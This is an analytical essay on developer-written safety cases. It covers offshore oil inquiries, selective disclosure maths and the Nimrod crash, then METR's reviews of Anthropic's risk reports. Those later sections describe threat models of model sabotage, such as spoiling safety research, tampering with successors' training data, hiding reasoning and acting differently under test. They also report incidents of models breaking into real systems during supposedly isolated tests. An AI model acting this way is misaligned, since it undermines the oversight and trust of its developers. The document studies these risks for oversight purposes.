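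Before Haddon-Cave, a senior railway inspector made a similar complaint at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which Cullen also led. The inspector testified that using consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective" unless the company did the work in-house and involved everyone. Senior executives told the inquiry they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. Nobody seems to have compared consultant-written and in-house safety cases for similar plants, so the argument against consultants also rests on testimony. But that testimony comes from people in very different industries, and it is consistent with offshore companies' decision to bring their risk assessment back in-house.

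### Whose knowledge got in

Critics on the side of the workforce saw an operator's safety case as management's work. Woolfson (1993), in *Five years later, they are still in peril on the sea*, doubted that workers had been genuinely involved in preparing the first cases. He said that nobody had given them the skills or the technical language to check management's work. Unions could appoint safety representatives on land but had no formal role offshore, where the workforce elected the representatives. The unions argued that representatives without their backing could not stand up to management, and employers replied that the unions were using safety to gain power. Woolfson, Foster and Beck concluded in *Paying for the Piper* that offshore safety had improved little or not at all.

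Whyte, Tombs and Smith (1995) interviewed 34 offshore workers for *Offshore Safety Management in the "New Era"*, and only three had been involved in preparing a safety case. One described a one-hour meeting in a platform's cinema. A company executive explained the process for half an hour and then invited questions, but nobody in the audience had seen the safety case, and nobody asked a question. At another meeting, workers wanted the lifeboats moved but learned that it was too late because the document was already final. The researchers found their interviewees in a union club and three pubs, and they stress that their pilot study could not represent the whole workforce.

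HSE's much larger survey found that workers felt more positive, but it too found that few ordinary workers had taken any active part. More than a fifth of ordinary workers thought that HSE was responsible for producing safety cases, which is a bad sign for an arrangement meant to make people feel that the safety case was their own. Managers admitted that their efforts to involve the workforce had had mixed success, partly because the risk calculations were so technical.

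Defenders of the regime can point out that the law requires operators to involve their workers. According to an HSE booklet for the industry, a duty holder must consult safety representatives when it prepares, revises or reviews a safety case, and must summarise the consultation in it. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, is stricter on paper. Under its *Involving the workforce* (2025), an operator must show, with adequate records, that it involved the workforce effectively while developing the case.

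A right to be consulted gives workers less influence if they are consulted only when the text is nearly finished. OEUK, the industry's trade body, concedes in *Safety Case Workforce Involvement* that companies have generally taken involvement to mean a review just before submission, and that these reviews can often be superficial. So the reply rebuts the claim that the regime ignores workers, but not the claim that they have little influence on what the operator writes.

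Having an outsider draft the safety case would not solve this, since a consultant or a regulator can ignore a welder as easily as a manager can. But an operator writing its own safety case could hire an outsider to get franker answers from its workers. HSE had hired Aberdeen University partly for that reason, and many of the workers whom Whyte and colleagues interviewed would not raise a safety problem with a manager for fear of losing their jobs.

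## How a commercial stake can distort a safety case

A company that writes its own safety case wants it accepted, because an oil operator earns nothing from a platform it isn't allowed to start up, and an AI developer earns little from a model it isn't allowed to release. Most of the distortion this stake can cause doesn't require lying. The company can choose which evidence to report, sincerely read mixed evidence as favourable, or define the scope so that it excludes an awkward hazard. These distortions need different remedies. A rule that made companies hand over every test result would deal with selective reporting, but it would do little about wishful reading or a narrow scope.

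### Five passes, out of how many?

Suppose a safe system passes a test nine times in ten and an unsafe one passes it half the time. A company reports five passes in its safety case. If it ran the test only five times, a safe system had a 59 per cent chance of producing that result (0.9 multiplied by itself five times) and an unsafe one had a 3 per cent chance. The result is therefore about 19 times as likely if the system is safe, so a reader who began at even odds should now be 95 per cent confident that it is.

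If the company ran ten tests and reported only the best five, the same five passes are much weaker evidence that the system is safe. The company could write that report whenever at least five of the ten tests went well, which happens almost always with a safe system but also 62 per cent of the time with an unsafe one. The ratio of the two probabilities falls to about 1.6 to 1, so the reader should be only 62 per cent confident that the system is safe.

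| Tests run | Chance that a safe system yields five passes to report | Chance that an unsafe one does | Odds in favour of "safe" | Reader's confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 89% | 11% | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 7 | 97% | 23% | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 62% | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 99% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Two extra tests weaken the evidence considerably, and with twenty the five passes are worthless. Yet every pass in the report is genuine, and an inspector who repeated the arithmetic or checked the laboratory records for those five tests would find nothing wrong. A single pass on one test that the company had committed to reporting would favour "safe" by 1.8 to 1, which is slightly better evidence than the best five results from ten tests.

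The hidden results can also be very bad. If five of the ten tests passed and five failed, a reader who saw all ten results should put the odds at about 165 to 1 against the system being safe.

The offshore staff who re-tested riser valves until they passed were selecting results in this way. Drug regulators have encountered the same problem on a larger scale. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) cites an accusation that GlaxoSmithKline withheld data linking its antidepressant Paxil to suicidal behaviour in teenagers. It also cites a Cochrane review which concluded that Roche had held back trial data to make its flu drug Tamiflu look more effective.

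### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have a reply to this worry called unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. If readers know what evidence exists, they can treat anything missing as bad news, so authors do better by showing everything.

Suppose the reader knows that each company ran ten tests and could show all the results. If every company showed only its best five, the reader would put the odds at 1.6 to 1 in favour of safety. A company with eight passes can improve on that by showing all ten results, which favour safety by about 4.4 to 1. Companies with nine or ten passes gain even more. Once all these companies have shown their full results, any company still showing just five passes must have seven at most, and a reader who works this out will put the odds at about 8 to 1 against safety. A company with seven passes then does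 better to show everything too, since its full results are only 2 to 1 against. The same reasoning then applies to a company with six. In the end only the companies with the worst results withhold any, and the reader knows that this is why they do.

For this to work, the reader must know that the evidence exists and be able to check it, and the author must be able to show it with little expense or trouble. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when the reader isn't sure that the evidence exists. Silence may then mean that the author has nothing to tell. Say the reader starts at even odds that the system is safe and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the company ran one further test. A reported pass would raise the reader's confidence to 64 per cent and a reported failure would cut it to 17 per cent. If the company says nothing, the reader's confidence should fall only to 42 per cent,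 so a company whose test failed keeps quiet. A company that never ran the test also sees the reader's confidence fall from 50 to 42 per cent, even though it hid nothing.

How often readers of a safety case are in this position depends on the industry. Riser valve tests on a platform are scheduled and take place with a crew present, so an inspector can work out roughly how many there should have been. An AI developer can rerun a test in an afternoon with a different prompt or a slightly different version of the model, and an outsider has no obvious way to count the attempts. It may not even be clear which attempts were tests and which were an engineer trying things out.

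People discount selected evidence too little even when they know how much there was to select from. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, ran an experiment in which a sender saw a hidden value and noisy clues to it, and could show some clues to a receiver. The receiver tried to guess the value, while the sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible. The sender could show one clue or three, from a pool that was either no larger than that or contained 10 or 50. Both players knew the size of the pool and how many clues the sender could show.

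Senders mostly showed their best clues, as the theory predicts, and did so more as the pool grew. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but not sceptical enough, and their guesses were too high in all six versions of the experiment. They made errors of about the same size whether the sender had left a slot empty or filled it with a flattering clue. Selecting flattering clues did more harm overall than leaving slots empty because it was much more common. These receivers were playing a game in a laboratory, and a regulator's specialists should do better with practice. But the specialists often won't know the size of the pool, which the receivers knew.

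Farina and colleagues point out that making senders in the experiment fill every slot achieves little when the pool of clues is large, because senders with plenty of good clues were already filling them. A regulation that demanded five test results would have the same weakness. The theory behind the experiment also complicates the advice to keep safety cases short, one of Haddon-Cave's six principles, because in that theory a message is less informative when its author can show fewer of the results they hold. A short document with the complete results in an annex would avoid this problem.

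A regulator could instead demand every result, but the company may then choose to test less. Herresthal models a company that tests a product and a regulator with a stricter safety standard. If the regulator is inclined to leave the product on sale and the company's standard is much laxer, the company stops testing early when it has to test in the open. Another round might turn up weak evidence of danger, and the regulator would then withdraw a product that the company would still want to sell. If the company can test in private, it keeps testing and withdraws the product itself if it finds strong evidence of danger. Both sides then do better than they would under open testing. When the two standards are close together, privacy only lets the company hide results, which leaves the regulator worse off.

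Herresthal's argument against openness depends on which decision the regulator initially favours. In the same model, if the regulator is inclined to refuse, the company has nothing to lose from testing in public and keeps testing until the deadline. A safety case should put the regulator in that position, because the company bears the burden of proof. Compulsory disclosure therefore looks safer before an approval than after it. Her main application is to drugs already on the market, and an AI model already in public use is in much the same situation.

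### Reading the evidence kindly

Suppose the company reports all ten results, seven passes and three failures. Taken at face value, they favour "unsafe" by about 2 to 1. An engineer who has spent three years on the system looks into the failures and finds that somebody had set up the equipment badly for one of them. Without that test, the odds become about 2.4 to 1 in favour of "safe". If the engineer finds a reason to set aside a second failure, the odds rise to 12 to 1.

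In this example each failure counts five to one against safety, while each pass counts only 1.8 to 1 in favour, so explaining away a failure improves the case far more than adding a pass. The engineer may be right both times, but people don't usually look for badly set-up equipment when the system passes.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes or wants to show. It is central to Nancy Leveson's argument against safety cases. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of lecture slides, she argues that someone can always produce an argument and some evidence that a system is safe, whether it is or not, and that people whose goal is to prove it safe will concentrate on the evidence that supports that conclusion. She proposes to stop basing certification on an argument for safety.

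In *NYTimes*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Leveson (2014) says that reviewers suffer from the same bias as the people who write the cases. She would rather have regulators require a specific process, and says in a follow-up that a company following one does not get to choose what to tell the regulator. She also reports that some of the American companies pressing for safety cases wanted to escape existing procedures and standards, and that these companies were mainly in industries with a poor safety culture. If she is right, the companies most eager to write their own safety cases may be those that would gain most from a lenient review.

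A required process removes much of the choice over which evidence to report, but less of the choice over how to interpret it, since somebody still has to decide whether a failed test was a fluke. Tracy White, another member of the list, made the usual objection to prescriptive rules, that people can follow every step without explaining why the steps were enough. Wishful thinking can therefore go unnoticed with a checklist too.

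Leveson's own work suggests changing the question instead, from whether a system is safe to how it could cause harm. Her slides describe an assessment of an American missile defence system in which analysts who were not advocates for the system looked for ways it could launch by accident. They found so many that the government delayed testing and deployment for six months. In many of the scenarios every component worked as intended, so an analyst who set out to show that the components were reliable could have succeeded and missed all of those scenarios. The example comes from Leveson, who developed the method the analysts used, and nobody asked a second team, for comparison, to show that the system was safe.

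Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say some objections to safety cases rest on false premises, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

There is little evidence that safety cases are worse in this respect than other methods. Leveson says that most of the published ones she has seen are incorrect, but gives no count. A member of the mailing list disagreed with her in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*. He knew assessors who worked mostly with safety cases, and saw no systematic bias in those assessors and no difference between how they worked and how assessors in civil aerospace work. He said some companies presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems. His experience counts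 against her claim about reviewers more than her claim about authors. He did see bias where a standard encourages it, for example through weak requirements for software that a company wants to reuse because it is "proven in use".

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar argument about AI developers in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects that writing a safety case would harm researchers' judgement by putting them "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He thinks the effect would be worse because a company that failed to make a good case would very likely carry on anyway. The researchers would know this and feel pressure to make the company look as good as possible. He would prefer companies to publish a risk report, which gathers the strongest evidence for and against danger and need not claim that the model is safe.

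Greenblatt admits that a risk report would not remove the pressure to play down problems. He also considers the objection that it shifts the burden of proof away from the developer. When evidence is sparse and the company controls most of it, the company's inability to show that its model is safe sounds like a reason to stop, but a lack of compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to continue. He agrees that the burden should be on the developer, and suggests that developers might still write a safety case for the risk report to include and criticise. But he doubts that a badly argued safety case would be enough to make anyone act.

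His remark about researchers is a prediction, and he cites no study of AI companies to support it. But it is plausible, because developers understand a new model much less well than engineers understand a valve, so they have less knowledge that could contradict a hopeful interpretation.

### Hazards outside the scope

A safety case can also mislead if it reports every result and interprets it fairly but leaves the main danger outside its scope. One of Tim Kelly's examples of a misleading claim is that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated. He worries that the hazard log behind the claim is usually messier than the claim suggests. The word "identified" is also a problem, because a company that identifies fewer hazards can support the claim more easily.

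Haddon-Cave found a version of this in military safety cases for old aircraft. These assessed the aircraft as designed and left out several decades of wear and deterioration. Even if every calculation was correct for the original design, it might not hold for the aircraft in its worn condition.

A similar complaint has come up in AI. Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, periodically publishes a Risk Report, in which it makes its case for how large the catastrophic risks from its models are. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed commentary, complains that some risks are conspicuously missing from the first report, which ran to 104 pages. It asks for a section headed "Risks Not Considered" that explains why they were left out, and says a sentence or two would be enough for some risks.

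A missing hazard doesn't prove a commercial motive, because every safety case has to limit its scope. But a missing hazard may be easier for outsiders to notice than a missing test result. The commentary's author needed only the document and some idea of what other companies worry about. This approach works for general categories of risk, but much less well for a hazard specific to one system, such as a hot pipe that runs close to a fuel tank.

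### The Nimrod safety case

RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had touched a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage, most probably after a tank overflowed during refuelling. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before.

In the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 (reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The safety case that the Ministry of Defence received took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review that the London Review of Books quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*.

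BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. The ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. BAE's predecessors had designed the aircraft and made the changes that created the danger: the original duct in about 1969, an extension in about 1979 and a permanent refuelling system in about 1989. A company assessing its own designs has an obvious reason to find them sound. Haddon-Cave's summary describes BAE's work as badly planned, rushed and full of errors, but doesn't accuse the company of protecting the old designs.

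BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fatal one, Hazard H73, was both, so BAE had identified the danger but not properly assessed it. At meetings in 2004 to hand over the work, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job, and according to Haddon-Cave it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. This was selective reporting, and unravelling could have defeated it, because the customer had the reports and only had to read them.

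Nobody reviewed BAE's work properly. The project team signed it off without reading the reports carefully, then rated H73 as "Tolerable" when it plainly was not. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, who asked no intelligent questions, and the company endorsed BAE's work without having read any of the reports. The theory that readers will draw the right conclusion from silence is of little help when they haven't read the document.

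Haddon-Cave attributed all this to a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case thought they already knew the answer, so it became paperwork. The flying record was also weak evidence. Thirty years without a certain kind of accident rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate higher than about one in ten years. The aircraft had also changed since 1969. By 2004 it had acquired two dangerous modifications, it was ageing, and the RAF had been flying it harder since the late 1990s. In November 2004, while the work was still going on, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave said should have been a wake-up call.

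The safety case also did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire started, although fuel and very hot pipes were close together there. Haddon-Cave found that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the case, and that very few of them knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave blamed design flaws and the cuts and upheaval at the ministry for the accident, and he wanted the armed forces to keep using safety cases. Leveson therefore goes too far when she says in her slides that the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. But he did share her objection to the method's starting point. One fault he listed in military safety cases was that their writers argued a platform was safe instead of asking why hazards might make it unsafe. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" to remind writers that their job was to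 manage risk, not to assume safety.

Nimrod is weaker evidence about commercial motives, because the ministry's team had no profits to protect and assumed the aircraft was safe as readily as BAE did. The team had its own pressures, as the organisation above it was trying to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years. Having the ministry write the safety case instead of BAE would therefore have replaced a commercial stake with a stake in cutting costs.

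### What the author stands to lose

If its system kills people, a company that wrote a misleading safety case faces lawsuits, perhaps prosecution, and the loss of customers. *No news is good news*, an economic model of disclosure and litigation, points out that concealing bad news is risky because the news may come out from another source and set off an expensive lawsuit. In Herresthal's model, the company would withdraw a product that failed its own safety standard, and she gives liability and reputation as reasons it might have such a standard. These penalties bring the company's interests closer to the regulator's. They also make compulsory disclosure work better, because companies in her model give up testing only when their standard is far from the regulator's.

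Conscience also helps a little. Farina and colleagues found that a minority of senders held back their most flattering clues when the hidden value was low, even though showing them would have paid better and broken no rule.

The fear of being caught works best on authors who know they have something to hide and has little effect on those who sincerely believe the system is safe, because they don't expect a lawsuit. Occidental had a platform to lose and still didn't assess what a fire would do to it. Blame can also come late. The Nimrod Review severely criticised eight people for their part in the safety case (three at BAE, three in the project team and two at QinetiQ), but only five years after the handover meetings. When accidents are very rare, most authors of bad safety cases will retire without having one. Liability also stops working once the damage exceeds what the company can pay,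 which is a serious limit for the catastrophes that frontier AI safety cases address.

The other reply is that a biased author may still know the most. The Military Aviation Authority, which Britain set up after the Nimrod Review, kept this principle. Its manual on safety cases for military aircraft, *MASSC*, makes the operator, "who understands the system", responsible for identifying and managing the risks.

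Knowledge matters partly because a tester needs it to choose tests worth running. Suppose an honest outsider picks a poor test, one that a safe system passes nine times in ten and an unsafe one eight times in ten. Ten passes out of ten then favour "safe" by only about 3 to 1, whereas five out of five on the better test in the earlier example favoured it by 19 to 1. An outsider who doesn't know where a system is likely to fail can work hard and report every result, yet give the reader little evidence of whether the system is safe.

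How far this applies to AI depends on the company. Greenblatt doesn't find it obvious that an outside group without a conflict of interest would do much better than the employees of a company with a relatively strong safety team. He still thinks independence helps, and that the best outsiders would have more expertise than most frontier companies' internal teams.

A reader can also use a biased author's knowledge if the author can't hide failures. Nine passes and one failure on the better test favour "safe" by about 40 to 1, whoever reports them, as long as the reader is sure there were only ten tests.

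## Developer-written cases checked by an outside reviewer

In most proposals for AI safety cases, the developer writes the case, an outside body reviews it to offset the developer's expected bias, and a board or a regulator decides. Anthropic has been trying out the first two steps since 2025, with its documents reviewed by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR published five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

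In the standard version of this arrangement, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, the developer prepares the safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines the case before it goes to the people who make the decision. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and decides. Buhl and colleagues want the developer to write the case because it has the expertise and resources, and can choose assessment methods that suit the particular system. Like Cullen, they also expect writing the case to help the developer, since a company that has to spell out its argument is more likely to notice the gaps.

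These are reasons to expect a well-informed document, but they give an outsider little reason to believe it, so a lot depends on the reviewer. Buhl and colleagues warn that developers and regulators still lack the people and procedures to review safety cases effectively. They want developers to build their own review teams and governments to help outside reviewers become established.

### The 2025 pilot

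In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial report on sabotage, meaning harm a model does on its own initiative that contributes to a later catastrophe. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model spoiling safety research or tampering with its successors' training data. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It relied on three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at long, complicated tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals.

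METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a review that took about two months, from 20 August to late October. A small METR team received the full report, the shortened version that Anthropic meant to publish, a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, and sample data from earlier tests. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

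METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Another was that Anthropic was not withholding anything its researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and why.

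A checklist like this helps with the problem Dye identified, that readers can infer little from silence when they don't know whether the evidence exists. Once a developer has stated in writing that nothing essential is missing, it can hide a bad result only by lying. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, and some of them might recognize a lie.

Anthropic later corrected one of its answers. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. That reasoning is less reliable as a guide if training has rewarded or punished the model for what it writes there. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

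Here Anthropic learned something about its own model because an outsider asked a question. The facts were in the company's records, but the people answering for it had them wrong. Occidental had a similar problem with what it knew about Piper Alpha.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those were new, so the drop slightly understates the changes. Anthropic's report improved, but a reader of the final text couldn't see how much of the improvement came from METR. A reviewer who suggests enough changes may also end up judging its own work, and no rule like the one for offshore verifiers prevented that here.

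Three significant issues remained, concerning the second and third claims and some of the nine routes. METR thought that the model might have bad motives its written reasoning didn't show, and that Anthropic was too confident that the model didn't behave differently when it recognised a test. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

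A non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to review METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that this was to protect confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. METR also found that Anthropic's cuts to Anthropic's own report were small and reasonable. It asked Anthropic to summarise some of the missing material on how large a step up Opus 4 was from earlier models, and Anthropic did.

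### Agreement with help from outside the document

The second review, in March 2026, covered a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR had the unredacted text, which included five passages missing from the public version. It also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested the assessment might have missed more.

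This time METR published two reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of 11 February, and a companion review covers a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR told readers to rely on the first review because it assessed the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. This largely solves the pilot's problem, since readers can see what the developer produced before the reviewer helped.

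METR also said that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't exist yet when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

The third review, in May 2026, covered the section of Anthropic's first Risk Report about the danger that a model might automate research and development. A model that could do research by itself might greatly speed up the invention of dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher there. From this it inferred that the model could not fully automate AI research, and therefore that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

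Anthropic had tests for this kind of ability, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they could no longer show its limits. So the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer the survey offered was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. The survey therefore couldn't distinguish an employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent from one who thought it was 0.1 per cent, and asking more than 16 people wouldn't have helped. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any number.

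A 40 per cent chance of replacing a junior researcher isn't a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe, because a good deal more would have to go wrong. But Anthropic gave no estimate of what might happen after the researcher was replaced.

The survey's wording may also have influenced people's answers. Its title named the capability level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the heading above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. It was more worried that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, as it had found in its own trials with software developers.

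Five of the 16 didn't give the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic mistakenly didn't go back to the other 11, some of whom might also have misread the question.

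One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and wrote in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that 15 people had given the lowest answer and one had given no direct answer. It describes Anthropic as having counted a missing response as a negative one.

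The other two steps of the argument had problems that better survey data wouldn't have fixed. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. Anthropic also used AI research as an early warning for every other field without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought it probably would be but wanted to see the argument, and said it lacked the expertise to conduct its own investigation of fields such as biology.

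METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated any risky field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

### Why the weak support mattered

Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, so having the developer write the case did no harm in that instance. But a decision-maker also needs to know whether the argument would have come out differently for a dangerous model. The survey might well have given the same result. If every employee had privately thought there was a one-in-three chance that the model could replace a junior colleague, Anthropic could still have reported exactly what it did. An argument like that is harmless only while models are weak, because it can't be relied on to identify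 a dangerous one. METR's review also didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

METR also became partly an author of the case it was reviewing. The evidence that persuaded it came from its own tests and from the public, so METR in effect supplied the evidence the case depended on. A reviewer that hadn't tested the model could only have said that Anthropic hadn't shown what it claimed. That finding would have been less informative about the risk but more useful for judging the document. If the developer bore the burden of proof, it would also have decided whether the case succeeded.

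Anthropic had better evidence than the survey but built its argument on the survey anyway. It later gave METR further material, including an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR said was meaningful evidence of lower risk. The usual reason for letting developers write their own cases is that they know the most, but Anthropic didn't provide this evidence until a reviewer asked for it.

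Supporters of the arrangement can fairly say that the review served its purpose, because METR found the weaknesses and published them. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication and a redaction right, the contractual power to remove non-public information from an outsider's report, but it used neither.

The review led mostly to changes in wording. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR also dropped two issues from an updated version of its review. The coarse answer scale, the doubts about employees' judgement and the gap between full automation and rapid progress remained. A reviewer can get a sentence corrected in a few weeks, but different evidence usually has to wait for the next report.

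### Two reviews in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic published its 186-page second Risk Report in August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment, the danger of models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but was less confident in it because its best tests no longer showed the models' limits.

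METR reviewed the misalignment section on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the result as METR questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

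So METR had less information than in the pilot, although Anthropic now rated the risk higher. The pilot's most useful discovery had come from a follow-up question about a checklist answer, and a review based on the document alone doesn't include follow-up questions. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, and they expected later reviews to follow different terms.

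The review of 5 November covered the section on automated research, and METR had much more access. It saw a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data from Anthropic. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its earlier reviews, METR mostly criticised Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its conclusions. This disagreement is more serious because crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger action.

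Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's July policy. Anthropic meets it when AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project and saw only the public text. She thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold, while Anthropic said in a securities filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" it.

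Readers of the November documents can check less than this suggests. Alongside the review, METR published its own assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for it. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a serious concern if the worry is that AI progress is too fast. As a result, members of the public, who already couldn't check Anthropic's conclusion, can't fully check METR's either.

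### Reviews at other developers

The two closest comparisons are at OpenAI, and both differ somewhat from the Anthropic review. In 2025 METR tested GPT-5 before its release and used an assurance checklist there too. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. METR was judging GPT-5 from its own tests, with OpenAI vouching for the conditions, whereas at Anthropic it was judging an argument the developer had written.

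In October 2025 METR also published a summary of its review of the methodology for gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly downloadable models. Reviewing a methodology is narrower than reviewing a whole safety case, because a safety case can use a sound method and still make a bad argument. The evidence on how outside review works for AI therefore comes mainly from one reviewer and one developer, and the developer volunteered. A company with more to hide might have declined or picked a more lenient reviewer.

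### What a reviewer can't reach

A reviewer can only ask for evidence that it has some idea exists. The August Risk Report disclosed that one of Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap that Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months. A reviewer couldn't have found the gap by reading the company's documents during that time, because the company didn't know about it. Hands-on testing can sometimes find faults like this. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks probing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities.

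Expecting to show evidence to an outsider can also make a company search more thoroughly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling records for METR in August found a fourth incident in a set the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. HSE had suspected a similar effect offshore, where expecting a critical reader seemed to help as much as the review itself.

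A reviewer also has to take some things on trust. In the pilot, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although Anthropic used them to argue that the model wasn't a dramatic leap. METR wanted to test the checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic openly called for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. A single interview is unlikely to expose a developer that set out to deceive, though it might reveal a careless mistake.

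Reviewers have a harder time changing which questions the developer chose to address. Anthropic decided which threats its Risk Report covered, how to divide them into claims and what would count as crossing a threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the August report left cyberattacks out of its main threats. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research, but in the February report it did not review the two on chemical and biological weapons. A reader who hears that METR agreed with Anthropic could easily think the agreement covered more than it did.

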